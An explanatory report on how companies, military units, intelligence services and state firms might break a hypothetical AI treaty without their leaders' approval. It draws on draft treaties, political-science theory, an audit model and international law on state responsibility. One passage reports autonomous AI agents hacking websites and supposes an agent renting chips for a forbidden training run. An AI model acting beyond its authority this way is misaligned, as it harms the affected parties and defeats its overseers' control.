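# Violations of an AI treaty by companies and state agencies acting without their leaders' approval

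## Who could break an AI treaty without the government's approval

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they, and the companies and agencies under their control, build or use artificial intelligence. No treaty that limits AI development is in force. Researchers have drafted several, and most of the writing on enforcement is about governments that sign and then cheat in secret. But a company, an army unit or an intelligence service could also break the limits without national leaders knowing, or while they prefer not to know.

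Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run is the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters, and FLOP are the individual additions and multiplications in it. Inspectors visit a commercial data centre in one member country and find records of a run four times the limit, which ended two months earlier. The country's president tells the other parties that he did not know about it. The records would look the same whether he is telling the truth, ordered the run himself, or changed the subject when an adviser mentioned it.

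### What a treaty might limit, and who owns it

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from real proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above it and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the invented run.

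An AI treaty could restrict more than training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would also require any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The draft would restrict research into better training methods and better chips as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, considers other rules, such as safety tests before a model's wide release and limits on military use.

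Many organisations could carry out a forbidden run. A thousand H100 chips working at half the peak speed given in the draft treaty would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. They would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price.

Most AI computing equipment belongs to companies. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, even the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United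 States support seem to belong mostly to companies. A government that signed an AI treaty would therefore be making promises about machines that mostly belong to companies, although its ministries could rent chips from them.

### Four cases

What the leaders knew, and what they did about it, gives four cases.

| Case | Meaning | In the invented country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered violation | A breach that the top leaders decided on | The president told the laboratory to do the run |
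| Unsanctioned violation | A breach by a company or state body that the top leaders neither ordered nor approved | The laboratory's managers decided, and told nobody in government |
| Tolerated violation | A breach that leaders know of or suspect and choose not to stop | An adviser passed on a rumour, and the president let it lie |
| Shielded violation | A breach whose author the government protects after discovery, by denial, refused access, pardon or lack of prosecution | The president calls the records a forgery and turns the inspectors away |

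"Top leaders" means the people who can commit the state to the treaty and order others to obey it, such as a president, a prime minister, or the senior committee of a ruling party. A general who approves a run on his own authority commits an unsanctioned violation, even if his approval looks official to other countries.

One breach can pass through several of these cases. Suppose the laboratory starts on its own in January. In March the energy ministry notices the electricity demand, asks about it and gets a vague answer. The cabinet hears of this and does nothing, so it is now tolerating the breach. Inspectors arrive in May. By then the country has a working model that nobody wants to delete, so the government denies everything, which is shielding. In the autumn the president approves a second, larger run, which is an ordered breach. The reverse can also happen, when a new president cancels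 a programme that the old one ordered and the unit running it carries on.

Shielding happens after a breach is discovered, so it can follow any of the other three. A government may protect a laboratory out of embarrassment or because the model is useful, even if it knew nothing of the breach beforehand. A cover-up is therefore weak evidence that anyone ordered the breach.

The other parties need to know whether the president ordered a training run or the laboratory acted alone, because the sensible response differs. If the president ordered it, asking him to stop is close to useless, and they have to put pressure on him. If the laboratory acted alone, he is the person best placed to help, because he can use the police, the licensing offices and the courts. International law may hold his state responsible in both cases, though on different grounds.

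### The possible violators

A private laboratory is the obvious candidate, since it has the chips, the staff and a commercial motive. It might break the treaty by continuing forbidden research, which leaves much less evidence than a giant training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so a government could miss one in its own country.

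A chip dealer could contribute to a treaty violation without training any AI. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows small lots of chips to stay outside monitored buildings as long as nobody joins them into a larger cluster, so a dealer could sell many small lots to buyers who then combine them. US export law, though not a treaty, already restricts chip sales. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a November 2026 report by the news agency AFP in the Straits Times, mentions scrutiny of the alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips to China.

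Military units matter most for treaty rules on how AI is used. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody has clearly defined which decisions humans must make. An officer who lets software choose targets and fire because the enemy's software is faster would probably do so without consulting the president.

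Intelligence agencies routinely keep secrets from most of their own government, and the same secrecy can prevent both foreign inspectors and ministers from learning what they are doing. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Scher cites the order as a precedent for leaders who want to show that compliance matters. It also suggests that Schlesinger could not be sure what his own staff had been doing.

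A state-owned firm could break the treaty without its government's approval. Its managers may have targets and rivals of their own, and a ministry does not get to see the firm's server logs just by owning its shares. Outsiders still tend to attribute everything such a firm does to the government, and sometimes they are right. Public and private projects are also hard to separate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* classifies a private project as mixed if a government provided more than a quarter of its funding.

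The newest potential violator is an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision and might act beyond its developer's instructions. According to AFP, OpenAI has admitted that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. An agent might similarly rent chips and start a training run that breaches a treaty, though nobody at the company asked for it. This would count as an unsanctioned breach by the company, but even its managers might truthfully say they did not know about it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP, imagines agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

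Theories of delegation address why bodies like these act independently even under clear orders. They start from the fact that someone who delegates a task cannot see everything that the person doing it sees.

### The assumption in verification work

Verification means the methods by which treaty parties check each other's compliance, and writers on AI verification have mostly considered violations that governments order. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat "sophisticated and well-resourced nation-state actors" as the main danger to an agreement. They have in mind the most advanced state services, with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend. Measures against such an opponent should make cheating vastly harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take over a hundred times longer. Baker and colleagues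 similarly hold that verification should work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance".

This choice of opponent rests on the unitary-state model, the assumption that a state acts as one decision-maker, so its leaders must have chosen any violation. Scher and Thiergart do not argue for the model. They adopt it by asking how the governments of the United States and China could check on each other, though they note that many of their methods would also serve domestic regulation.

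A report on verification can reasonably start by assuming that the violator is a state, because a treaty has to overcome distrust between governments. Scher and Thiergart also expected the big AI projects of the future to involve the state. A state is also the strongest attacker to design against. A company cannot forge customs records or order the police to delay an inspector, so a system that catches a determined state should catch most companies as well.

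That last argument holds fairly well for detection. It is less useful for working out who decided on a hidden run, because detecting the run reveals nothing about the chain of command behind it. When a laboratory acts against its government's wishes, the government can also search the premises and protect the employee who reports the run, but a design that treats every government as the adversary makes no use of this help. A treaty partner is also a single opponent, whereas tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance the frontier, by a rough estimate that Scher repeats. Scher and Thiergart list less capable adversaries among the subjects for future work.

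Scher's 2026 paper covers three kinds of violator: covert state projects, established and generally law-abiding developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and rogue academics with few resources. These categories don't distinguish a covert project ordered by a president from one that a spy chief runs without the president's approval. Scher does propose that world leaders declare taking part in forbidden research a serious offence "even if directed by a superior", which would include a superior acting without the leaders' approval. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty touches on the issue briefly. It requires a party that "discovers" an oversized training run to report and halt it, which implies that someone other than the government started the run.

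### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, there is no AI treaty. The closest thing is a handful of understandings between the United States and China. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held talks on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The two sides did promise further talks and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor whom AFP consulted also wanted to know who would staff each end of the channel, which may be the more important question for a breach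 that the leaders never approved.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Volný, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, and asks whether a commander could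 approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without those details, a field commander could hardly tell whether he was breaking it.

Nothing later has gone further. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability", which covers the whole relationship. On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi would meet within days, for the fourth time that year. It added that a memorandum between the two militaries on preventing accidents was moving slowly amid differing views within the US administration.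 The US government was not acting as a single decision-maker even on accident prevention.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft treaty does not yet exist. Evidence on how people might violate an AI treaty therefore has to come from other treaties, breaches of existing AI rules, and draft AI treaties.

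### Finding the breach and finding who knew

The If Anyone Builds It draft would require a government to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, and to answer another party's concern within five days. That could well be enough to establish whether the hypothetical training run took place, since chips, power records and a finished model are physical things or leave physical traces. It would be harder to establish what the president knew, because the evidence lies in minutes, private messages and people's memories, most of them in the hands of the government under suspicion. A lack of written records would prove little, because a leader who would rather not know can arrange for nobody to write to him. In the closest historical cases, proof of who knew has tended to come from sworn testimony, opened archives and criminal trials, often years after the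 breach, whereas the other parties would have to choose their response in the first weeks.

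## Theories of why parts of a state break its promises

Political scientists have debated since the 1960s how far a government's acts follow from its leaders' decisions. Few had AI in mind, but their work addresses the problem facing the hypothetical president's treaty partners.

Much of this work uses the terms principal and agent. A principal delegates a task, and an agent carries it out with information and aims of its own. A president is the principal and the army his agent, and a ministry has much the same relationship with a laboratory it licenses. The agent usually learns first how the task is going. *Principals with Agency*, a 2022 study of American civilian leaders and their military advisers, describes two ways officers can use this advantage. They can omit or slant facts that civilians cannot check, and they can declare some operations impossible, which narrows the choice civilians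 think they have. The standard remedy is for the principal to monitor the agent and punish disobedience. Monitoring fails if the monitor depends on the agent for information, as a ministry would if it had to ask the laboratory's own engineers what the server logs meant.

### Old routines under new orders

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) is the best-known attack on the unitary-state model. It uses that model and two alternatives to explain the American decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles there. With the unitary-state model, an analyst lists the options a state had, works out what each would have led to, and infers from the choice what the state wanted. In Allison's organisational model, a government is a collection of large organisations, and most of what it does is the output of their routines. Leaders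 can start or stop a routine, but they can seldom create a new one in a week. In his model of bureaucratic politics, senior officials with different jobs and interests bargain with each other, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

Allison compared an observer of foreign policy to someone who sees only the moves of a chess game projected on a screen. The observer would at first assume that one player was moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games, he might suspect that the player was a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by its own rules, or a group of people bargaining over every move.

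No large organisation could work without routines, because treating every problem as new would take more time and information than it has. Krasner (1972) accepts this in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, an article criticising Allison. But routines also mean that an organisation tends to offer its leaders whatever it has already prepared. When American spy planes found the missiles in Cuba, the Air Force had a plan for a massive bombardment to accompany an invasion but none for a small strike, so it talked to the President's advisers about some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known missile sites.

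If a government signed an AI treaty, its army and intelligence services would still have contracts, budgets and research programmes from before the signature. A unit might carry on with a forbidden training run simply because nobody had rewritten its instructions, without meaning to defy the government. In the bureaucratic politics explanation, an official who argued against the treaty in cabinet and lost goes on resisting it from inside his own department. An investigator would look for an order that was never sent in the first case and for a person with a motive in the second.

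Both models have had critics. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper and concluded that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Krasner objected that routines can only account for small changes from one year to the next. When he wrote, President Nixon had just visited China, which no routine would have predicted. An AI treaty would also be a sharp break with past policy, so routines would explain very little about why a country signed it. They are more useful for explaining what happens inside its ministries afterwards.

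### Leaders decide how closely to look

Krasner argued mainly that agencies have as much freedom as leaders allow them. An American president appoints the department heads, decides who gets to talk to him, and can move money and tasks from one agency to another. He can make the agencies give him alternatives on any subject that interests him. On other subjects they set policy to suit themselves, though they still try to avoid angering him. So when agencies worked against each other or the national interest, Krasner blamed the leaders for failing to take control.

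Krasner thought it was dangerous to believe that leaders cannot control their bureaucracies, because a leader with a bad policy, or none, can then blame the bureaucracy. Many would rather look ineffectual than wicked. He was thinking of voters, who have no reason to throw out an official if the next one will be just as helpless. Treaty partners would likewise have no reason to penalise a government for what its laboratories do if they accepted that it could not control them.

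Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they reach them. During the blockade of Cuba, President Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull its line in from 800 miles to 500 to give the Soviet leader more time to decide, and the Navy did not promptly obey. It also forced Soviet submarines to the surface without Kennedy and his advisers knowing it had made contact with any Soviet vessels. Both happened while Kennedy was giving the crisis almost all his time. Keeping a treaty consists almost entirely of carrying out a decision already made, so this concession weakens Krasner's argument more for treaty compliance than for the choice of policy.

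The comparison is limited because the blockade lasted days, with ships spread over millions of square miles, whereas a treaty runs for years. A president has time to replace a disobedient chief or send in auditors, but he also has time to lose interest, and then Krasner's argument applies in full.

Newer evidence supports Krasner on how much leaders choose. *Principals with Agency* compares three American policy disputes, over special operations forces, cyber operations and nuclear weapons. In the first, the military had a near-monopoly on expertise, and civilian leaders deferred to it. In the other two, leaders had credible advice from elsewhere, and the military still got the policy it wanted even though the president had initially preferred the opposite. Lack of information therefore can't be the whole explanation. The study suggests that the most likely reason is political, since opposing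 military advice can hurt a leader and following it gives the leader someone to blame. Because the leaders knew what they were agreeing to, these cases resemble tolerated violations much more than a programme that a unit hides from the president.

Krasner's claim is also hard to disprove, because whenever an agency disobeys, he can reply that the leader was not paying enough attention. The missile crisis is a valuable case because that reply is so weak there. Still, his argument is useful to treaty partners, who can ask after a breach what the president had done beforehand to find out about violations.

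### Promises that leaders cannot deliver

A leader may pay attention, want to comply, and still fail. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as two games that a leader plays at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home whose support the deal needs, who can include legislators, interest groups and government agencies. Putnam called all the deals these domestic groups would accept the "win-set". If a leader signs a deal outside it, the state may break its word against the leader's wishes. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as opposed to voluntary defection, in which a government cheats because it benefits from cheating. For example, President Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the US Senate refused to ratify it.

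Putnam used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic process a deal must pass through before the state can endorse it or carry it out. His account fits well when a president signs a cap on AI training and then fails to get a licensing law through parliament, or passes the law but a court strikes it down after a company sues. It fits a hidden training run less well. Other governments can see a lost vote, whereas nobody votes on a run that a laboratory keeps secret. In both cases the leader has failed to deliver compliance at home, but the remedy for a lost vote is a larger coalition, while a secret run calls for inspectors.

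Putnam's theory also gives a reason to doubt leaders who say they lack control at home. A negotiator with a small win-set may get better terms by saying that his parliament would never accept further concessions. Leaders therefore have an incentive to exaggerate how little they control, and they would have the same incentive after a breach. Putnam accepted that voluntary and involuntary defection may be hard to tell apart in practice.

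### Officials who defend a treaty, and breaches nobody chose

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, saw government agencies as one of a treaty's main supports. Abram Chayes was a law professor at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes had been Under Secretary of the US Air Force. Like Allison, they thought organisations run on routines, but they drew a hopeful conclusion from this. Once a treaty is in an organisation's rule book, following it is normal, and an official who wants to break it outright has to persuade colleagues who can point to the rule. Ministries may also have bargained for years over the treaty, and some of the negotiators go on to run it and do not want it to fail.

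Chayes and Chayes give an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space but a treaty with the Soviet Union forbade tests of their components. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check each proposed test against a set of internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. They doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Similarly, a compliance office inside an AI laboratory might prevent many breaches, but foreign governments could have no way of knowing.

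Chayes and Chayes also think that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They name three more common causes of violations, the first of which is unclear language. Officials who dislike a treaty usually argue about what its words mean rather than propose to violate it. Under a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, a laboratory might train one model in three consecutive runs of 8 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 2.4 × 10²⁴. Unless the treaty specifies whether to add the runs together, the laboratory's lawyers could tell the ministry in good faith that the laboratory has complied.

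States also break promises because they lack the capacity to keep them, and this matters most when a treaty concerns private conduct. A state can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not conducting any, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions it has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes a law, detailed regulations, inspectors and money. An AI treaty would also mostly concern private conduct. Even rich states that want to enforce such rules can fail. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments controlled such exports.

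The figures that Chayes and Chayes give on capacity come from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the member states had fully reported their use of the gases, as the treaty required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. These figures are weak evidence about hidden breaches because they count missing reports. They also do not compare states of similar capacity and different willingness, so they cannot show how much of the failure was due to each. Chayes and Chayes hold that nobody can measure how well states keep treaties in general.

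The last cause of violations is delay. The social and economic changes a treaty requires take years, so a count of breaches soon after signature may be misleading. An AI treaty would have an early period in which its limits were in force but the licensing office was still hiring staff.

Chayes and Chayes treat these explanations as similar to legal defences, which a state can use only if it acted in good faith. But a government that ignored violations can offer the same defences as one that tried and failed to prevent them. It can even keep its capacity low on purpose, for example by giving its inspectorate four staff and no right of entry. A treaty partner judging such a defence would therefore need to examine the inspectorate's budget and legal powers as well as the breach.

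### Easy treaties and demanding ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied to Chayes and Chayes and others who thought that help and persuasion do more for compliance than punishment. They accepted that states mostly keep their treaties, but argued that states may choose to sign treaties that ask little of them. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because the orchestra plays as few wrong notes as ever after a 75% cut in rehearsals, without noticing that it now plays easier music.

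Some scholars define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required both sides to cut their number of launchers but allowed their total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, roughly in line with what they were already planning. Compliance with such a treaty is little evidence of what states would do under a deeper one.

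Deeper treaties are harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side would answer a breach with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, and beyond a cut of about 37% even endless retaliation is not enough. To deter a breach, the punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the breach would benefit it, even if the breach does little harm to others.

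They also dispute that breaches are mostly innocent. A historian they quote says Japan systematically, and often secretly, broke the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922. Vague wording explains some of this, but not a cruiser 20% heavier than announced. One weakness in their argument, which they admit, is that nobody can directly observe how much a state would gain by cheating. Another is that the nuclear and conventional arms treaties of around 1990 required large changes from states but had little enforcement. They discount those treaties because the Soviet system was collapsing, which is reasonable but also excludes some of the best evidence against them.

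By this definition, a rule requiring safety tests that companies already run would be shallow. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be very deep, because it would forbid training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which companies would have strong commercial reasons to continue. Downs and colleagues would expect such a treaty to need heavy penalties, but their model includes only states. If a laboratory decides whether to break the rules, a penalty on the state deters the laboratory only to the extent that the government passes the penalty on.

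How easily a government can catch its own violators depends partly on the technology. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied attempts to limit 24 modern military technologies. For each, they asked how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, a treaty needs close inspection. If the technology is widespread, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear material has only the first problem, because it sits in a few isolated places, so states have let inspectors in. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since about 1970 have both problems, and states have reached almost no arms control agreements on them. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has had serious verification problems.

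Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group of difficult technologies. They suggest that states might do better to regulate how others use AI than what AI they possess, though states could then respond only after the damage was done. Five technologies are few to generalise from, and a cap on very large training runs may be easier to check than the military software they had in mind, because those runs take place in large buildings full of chips.

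A government's own auditors pose much less of an espionage risk than foreign inspectors, so a company or army that would never admit foreigners might admit the auditors. Treaty partners would then have to rely on each government to police its own people, and whether a government does so depends on what it gains.

### An audit model

The following calculation involves a laboratory, its government, and the other treaty parties as a group. The numbers are illustrative and unmeasured, and the units could be millions of dollars.

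The laboratory gains 100 by violating the treaty and pays a fine of 400 if the government catches it. If it expects no audits, its probability of being caught is 0.1 and the expected fine is 0.1 × 400 = 40. This is less than its gain, so it violates the treaty. If it expects audits, the probability is 0.4 and the expected fine is 160, so it complies.

The government first decides whether to audit, and the laboratory sees that decision before it acts. Audits cost the government 30. If the laboratory violates, the treaty partners detect it with probability 0.3 and impose a penalty of 200 on the state, an expected loss of 60. The government considers only its own losses, not any income from fines, so it audits because 30 is less than 60.

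| Situation | Cost if it audits | Cost if it does not | What the government does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full penalty of 200 | 30 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | Audits |
| A plea of ignorance cuts the penalty to 80 | 30 | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | Stops auditing |
| Full penalty, and the state gains 40 from the violation | 30 | 60 − 40 = 20 | Looks away |

Leniency towards governments that did not know about a violation can therefore make governments less likely to know. In the second row, the president's plea is honest, but he does not know about the run because he has stopped paying for the audits that would have prevented it. With these numbers, he stops the audits once the plea brings the penalty below 100. If partners insisted on a penalty of 80, they could keep the audits going only by raising their chance of detecting a violation above 0.375.

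They could also offer the lower penalty only to governments that have audited. Skipping the audits would then cost 60 again, and the government would go back to auditing, at a cost of 30. How far international law accepts a plea of ignorance is a separate question, but the calculation supports rules that base the penalty on what a government did to find out about violations.

In the third row, the government wants the result of the violation, perhaps because it expects to use the finished model or tax the company that sells it. Not auditing costs 60 minus the state's gain, which is less than the cost of audits once the gain exceeds 30. Beyond that point, even the full penalty does not make audits worthwhile for the government. This is a tolerated violation, and it fits Krasner's account because the government's ignorance follows from what it values.

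Now suppose the government has found a violation, perhaps because the laboratory misjudged the risk. If it keeps quiet, it still faces an expected penalty of 60. If it reports the violation, its partners will certainly penalise it, so it reports only if that penalty is below 60. A treaty that imposed the full 200 on every state with a violation, however it came to light, would give the government a strong reason to stay silent. If reporting also means shutting down the run and giving up a gain of 40, the government reports only if the penalty is below 20.

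Downs and colleagues' point about depth applies when the laboratory has more to gain from a violation. If a forbidden model is worth 200 to the laboratory, the expected fine of 160 no longer deters it, even with audits. The government would then be paying 30 for audits that don't change the laboratory's behaviour. To restore deterrence, it would have to raise the fine above 500, since 0.4 × 500 = 200. A company close to a very valuable model might be unable to pay such a fine, so the law would have to threaten its managers with personal penalties or take away its chips.

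### What a denial is worth

If a president denies having known about a breach, the denial shouldn't change how likely treaty partners think it is that he knew, because he would deny it whether or not he did. A leader's statement is evidence of what he knew only if leaders who knew are more or less likely to make it than leaders who didn't.

Whether a leader opens the site, by contrast, is evidence of whether that leader was complicit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of unaware leaders would admit inspectors at once but only 10% of complicit ones would. Out of 100 unaware and 100 complicit leaders, 80 unaware and 10 complicit ones would open the site, so opening it lowers the chance of complicity from 50% to about 11%. Of the 110 who would refuse, 90 would be complicit, so a refusal raises the chance to about 82%.

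Both results depend on how much an innocent leader risks by letting inspectors in, and the spread of the technology affects that risk. If the forbidden run took place in a data centre that also held the army's files and the designs of a dozen companies, perhaps only 30% of unaware presidents would open it. Suppose 10% of complicit presidents would still open it, and the chance of complicity was 50% beforehand. Opening the site would lower that chance to 25%, but refusing would raise it only to about 56%, so a refusal would be weak evidence of complicity. Treaty partners who want more informative tests have a reason to agree beforehand on inspections that protect unrelated secrets.

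Guilty leaders can also learn that they will be judged by whether they open the site to inspectors. If they had a month to move the chips and wipe the records, perhaps half of them would welcome the inspectors, and opening the site would still leave about a 38% chance that the leaders were complicit. This is a reason to set short deadlines, which give them less time to hide evidence.

### What the models leave out

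Random audits would change the first result. If the laboratory could not predict audits, auditing slightly more than half the time would be enough to deter it, because the average chance of being caught would then exceed 0.25 and the expected fine would exceed 100. These audits would cost the government little more than 15, so it would keep auditing even when the plea of ignorance makes its loss from a violation 24. But this works only if the laboratory believes the government will keep auditing, and governments tend to cut inspection budgets in quiet years.

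In the model, the government is a single decision-maker, an assumption that researchers in this field set out to question. Real auditors are also agents with their own interests. They may come from the industry and hope to return to it, or report to a minister who wants the laboratory to succeed. An inspectorate might find a violation and not tell the president, and treaty partners would then face two unsanctioned decisions, one by the laboratory and one by the inspectors.

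Fines also work badly on state bodies. If a government fines its own army 400, the money moves from one public account to another, and the officer who approved the run pays nothing. To deter military units and intelligence agencies, a government has to threaten individuals with dismissal or prosecution. Secrecy also lowers the chance of detection, possibly well below the 0.1 that the model assumes for a laboratory without audits.

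The calculation leaves out the sense of obligation that Chayes and Chayes describe. Some engineers will refuse to take part in a forbidden run because it is illegal, and some will report it even when doing so hurts them. If many people behave like this, a treaty can hold with weaker penalties than those calculated. The model also covers only a single breach, whereas treaty partners deal with each other for years and can respond to a violation in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another.

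The denial example covers only a president who knew about the violation and one who did not. The president who changed the subject when his adviser mentioned a rumour fits neither case. He might willingly open the site to inspectors, since he does not know what they will find there.

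## When international law holds a state answerable for its companies and agencies

For most treaty breaches, a court would have to decide whether the act counts as an act of the state and whether it broke one of the state's obligations. It would not need to find out what the president knew. Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state's responsibility does not normally depend on anyone's intent or fault, though a particular treaty can add that requirement, as the Genocide Convention does. Who carried out a prohibited training run matters much more, because a state is responsible for the actions of an army unit that disobeys its president but usually not for those of a private laboratory.

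The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's. The main ones are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but did not make them a treaty. Courts still treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The Commission's commentary (International Law Commission, 2007) supports each article with rulings and past disputes.

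### Officials who disobey

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. An organ can be a ministry, a court, an army or a town council, and an official's rank makes no difference. The rule applies even if the central government has no power over the organ. In 1999 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ordered the United States to do all it could to delay the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The decision lay with the Governor of Arizona, and the Court held that the Governor had to act in line with the country's international commitments. Likewise, a provincial government that carried out a forbidden training run in its own computing centre would put the country in breach. A state is also responsible for a body it has declared independent if that body acts in practice as part of the government.

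Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's even when the organ exceeds its powers or ignores its orders. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to a barracks when they failed, and shot him. A French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible, regardless of whether the officers' superiors had countermanded an order, because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them.

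In 1898 the Spanish government explained why a state should answer for officials who disobey orders. In most cases, it argued, there would be no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders, so a state that could plead disobedience would be free to commit abuses. Treaty partners who discovered an army's hidden training run would have the same problem, but under Article 7 they could claim that the state broke the treaty without first proving that the army had acted on orders.

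A state is not responsible for what its officials do as private individuals. An officer who rented chips at home with his own money would probably be acting privately. If he used the army's computers or ordered his subordinates to help, the state would be responsible, even if a company had bribed him. According to the Commission, this distinction may not matter when the conduct is systematic or recurrent, because the state then knew or ought to have known of it and should have stopped it.

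The president's orders may still matter; the Commission notes that disobedience can be relevant to whether the state has broken the obligation at all. If a treaty obliges governments to take reasonable steps to prevent forbidden runs, a clear prohibition backed by inspections is evidence that this government took them. But the prohibition is no defence if the treaty forbids the state to carry out such runs.

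### Companies with public powers or under orders

The conduct of private people and companies generally does not count as the state's. Article 5 makes an exception for bodies that are not part of the state but exercise governmental powers under its law. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. Arrests by its guards count as acts of the state, but its ticket sales do not.

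A private auditor that a government empowered to approve training runs on its behalf could fall under this article. If it did, its approval of a forbidden run would be an act of the state. A laboratory would not fall under the article merely because it held a licence to train models, since the law must give the company public authority and a licence only permits it to do business.

Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the act that broke the rules. If a defence ministry hired a laboratory to train a forbidden model, the state would be responsible for the training run. If the ministry ordered a lawful model and the laboratory built a forbidden one, the state would usually not be responsible, because a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not take on the risk that they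 will carry them out unlawfully.

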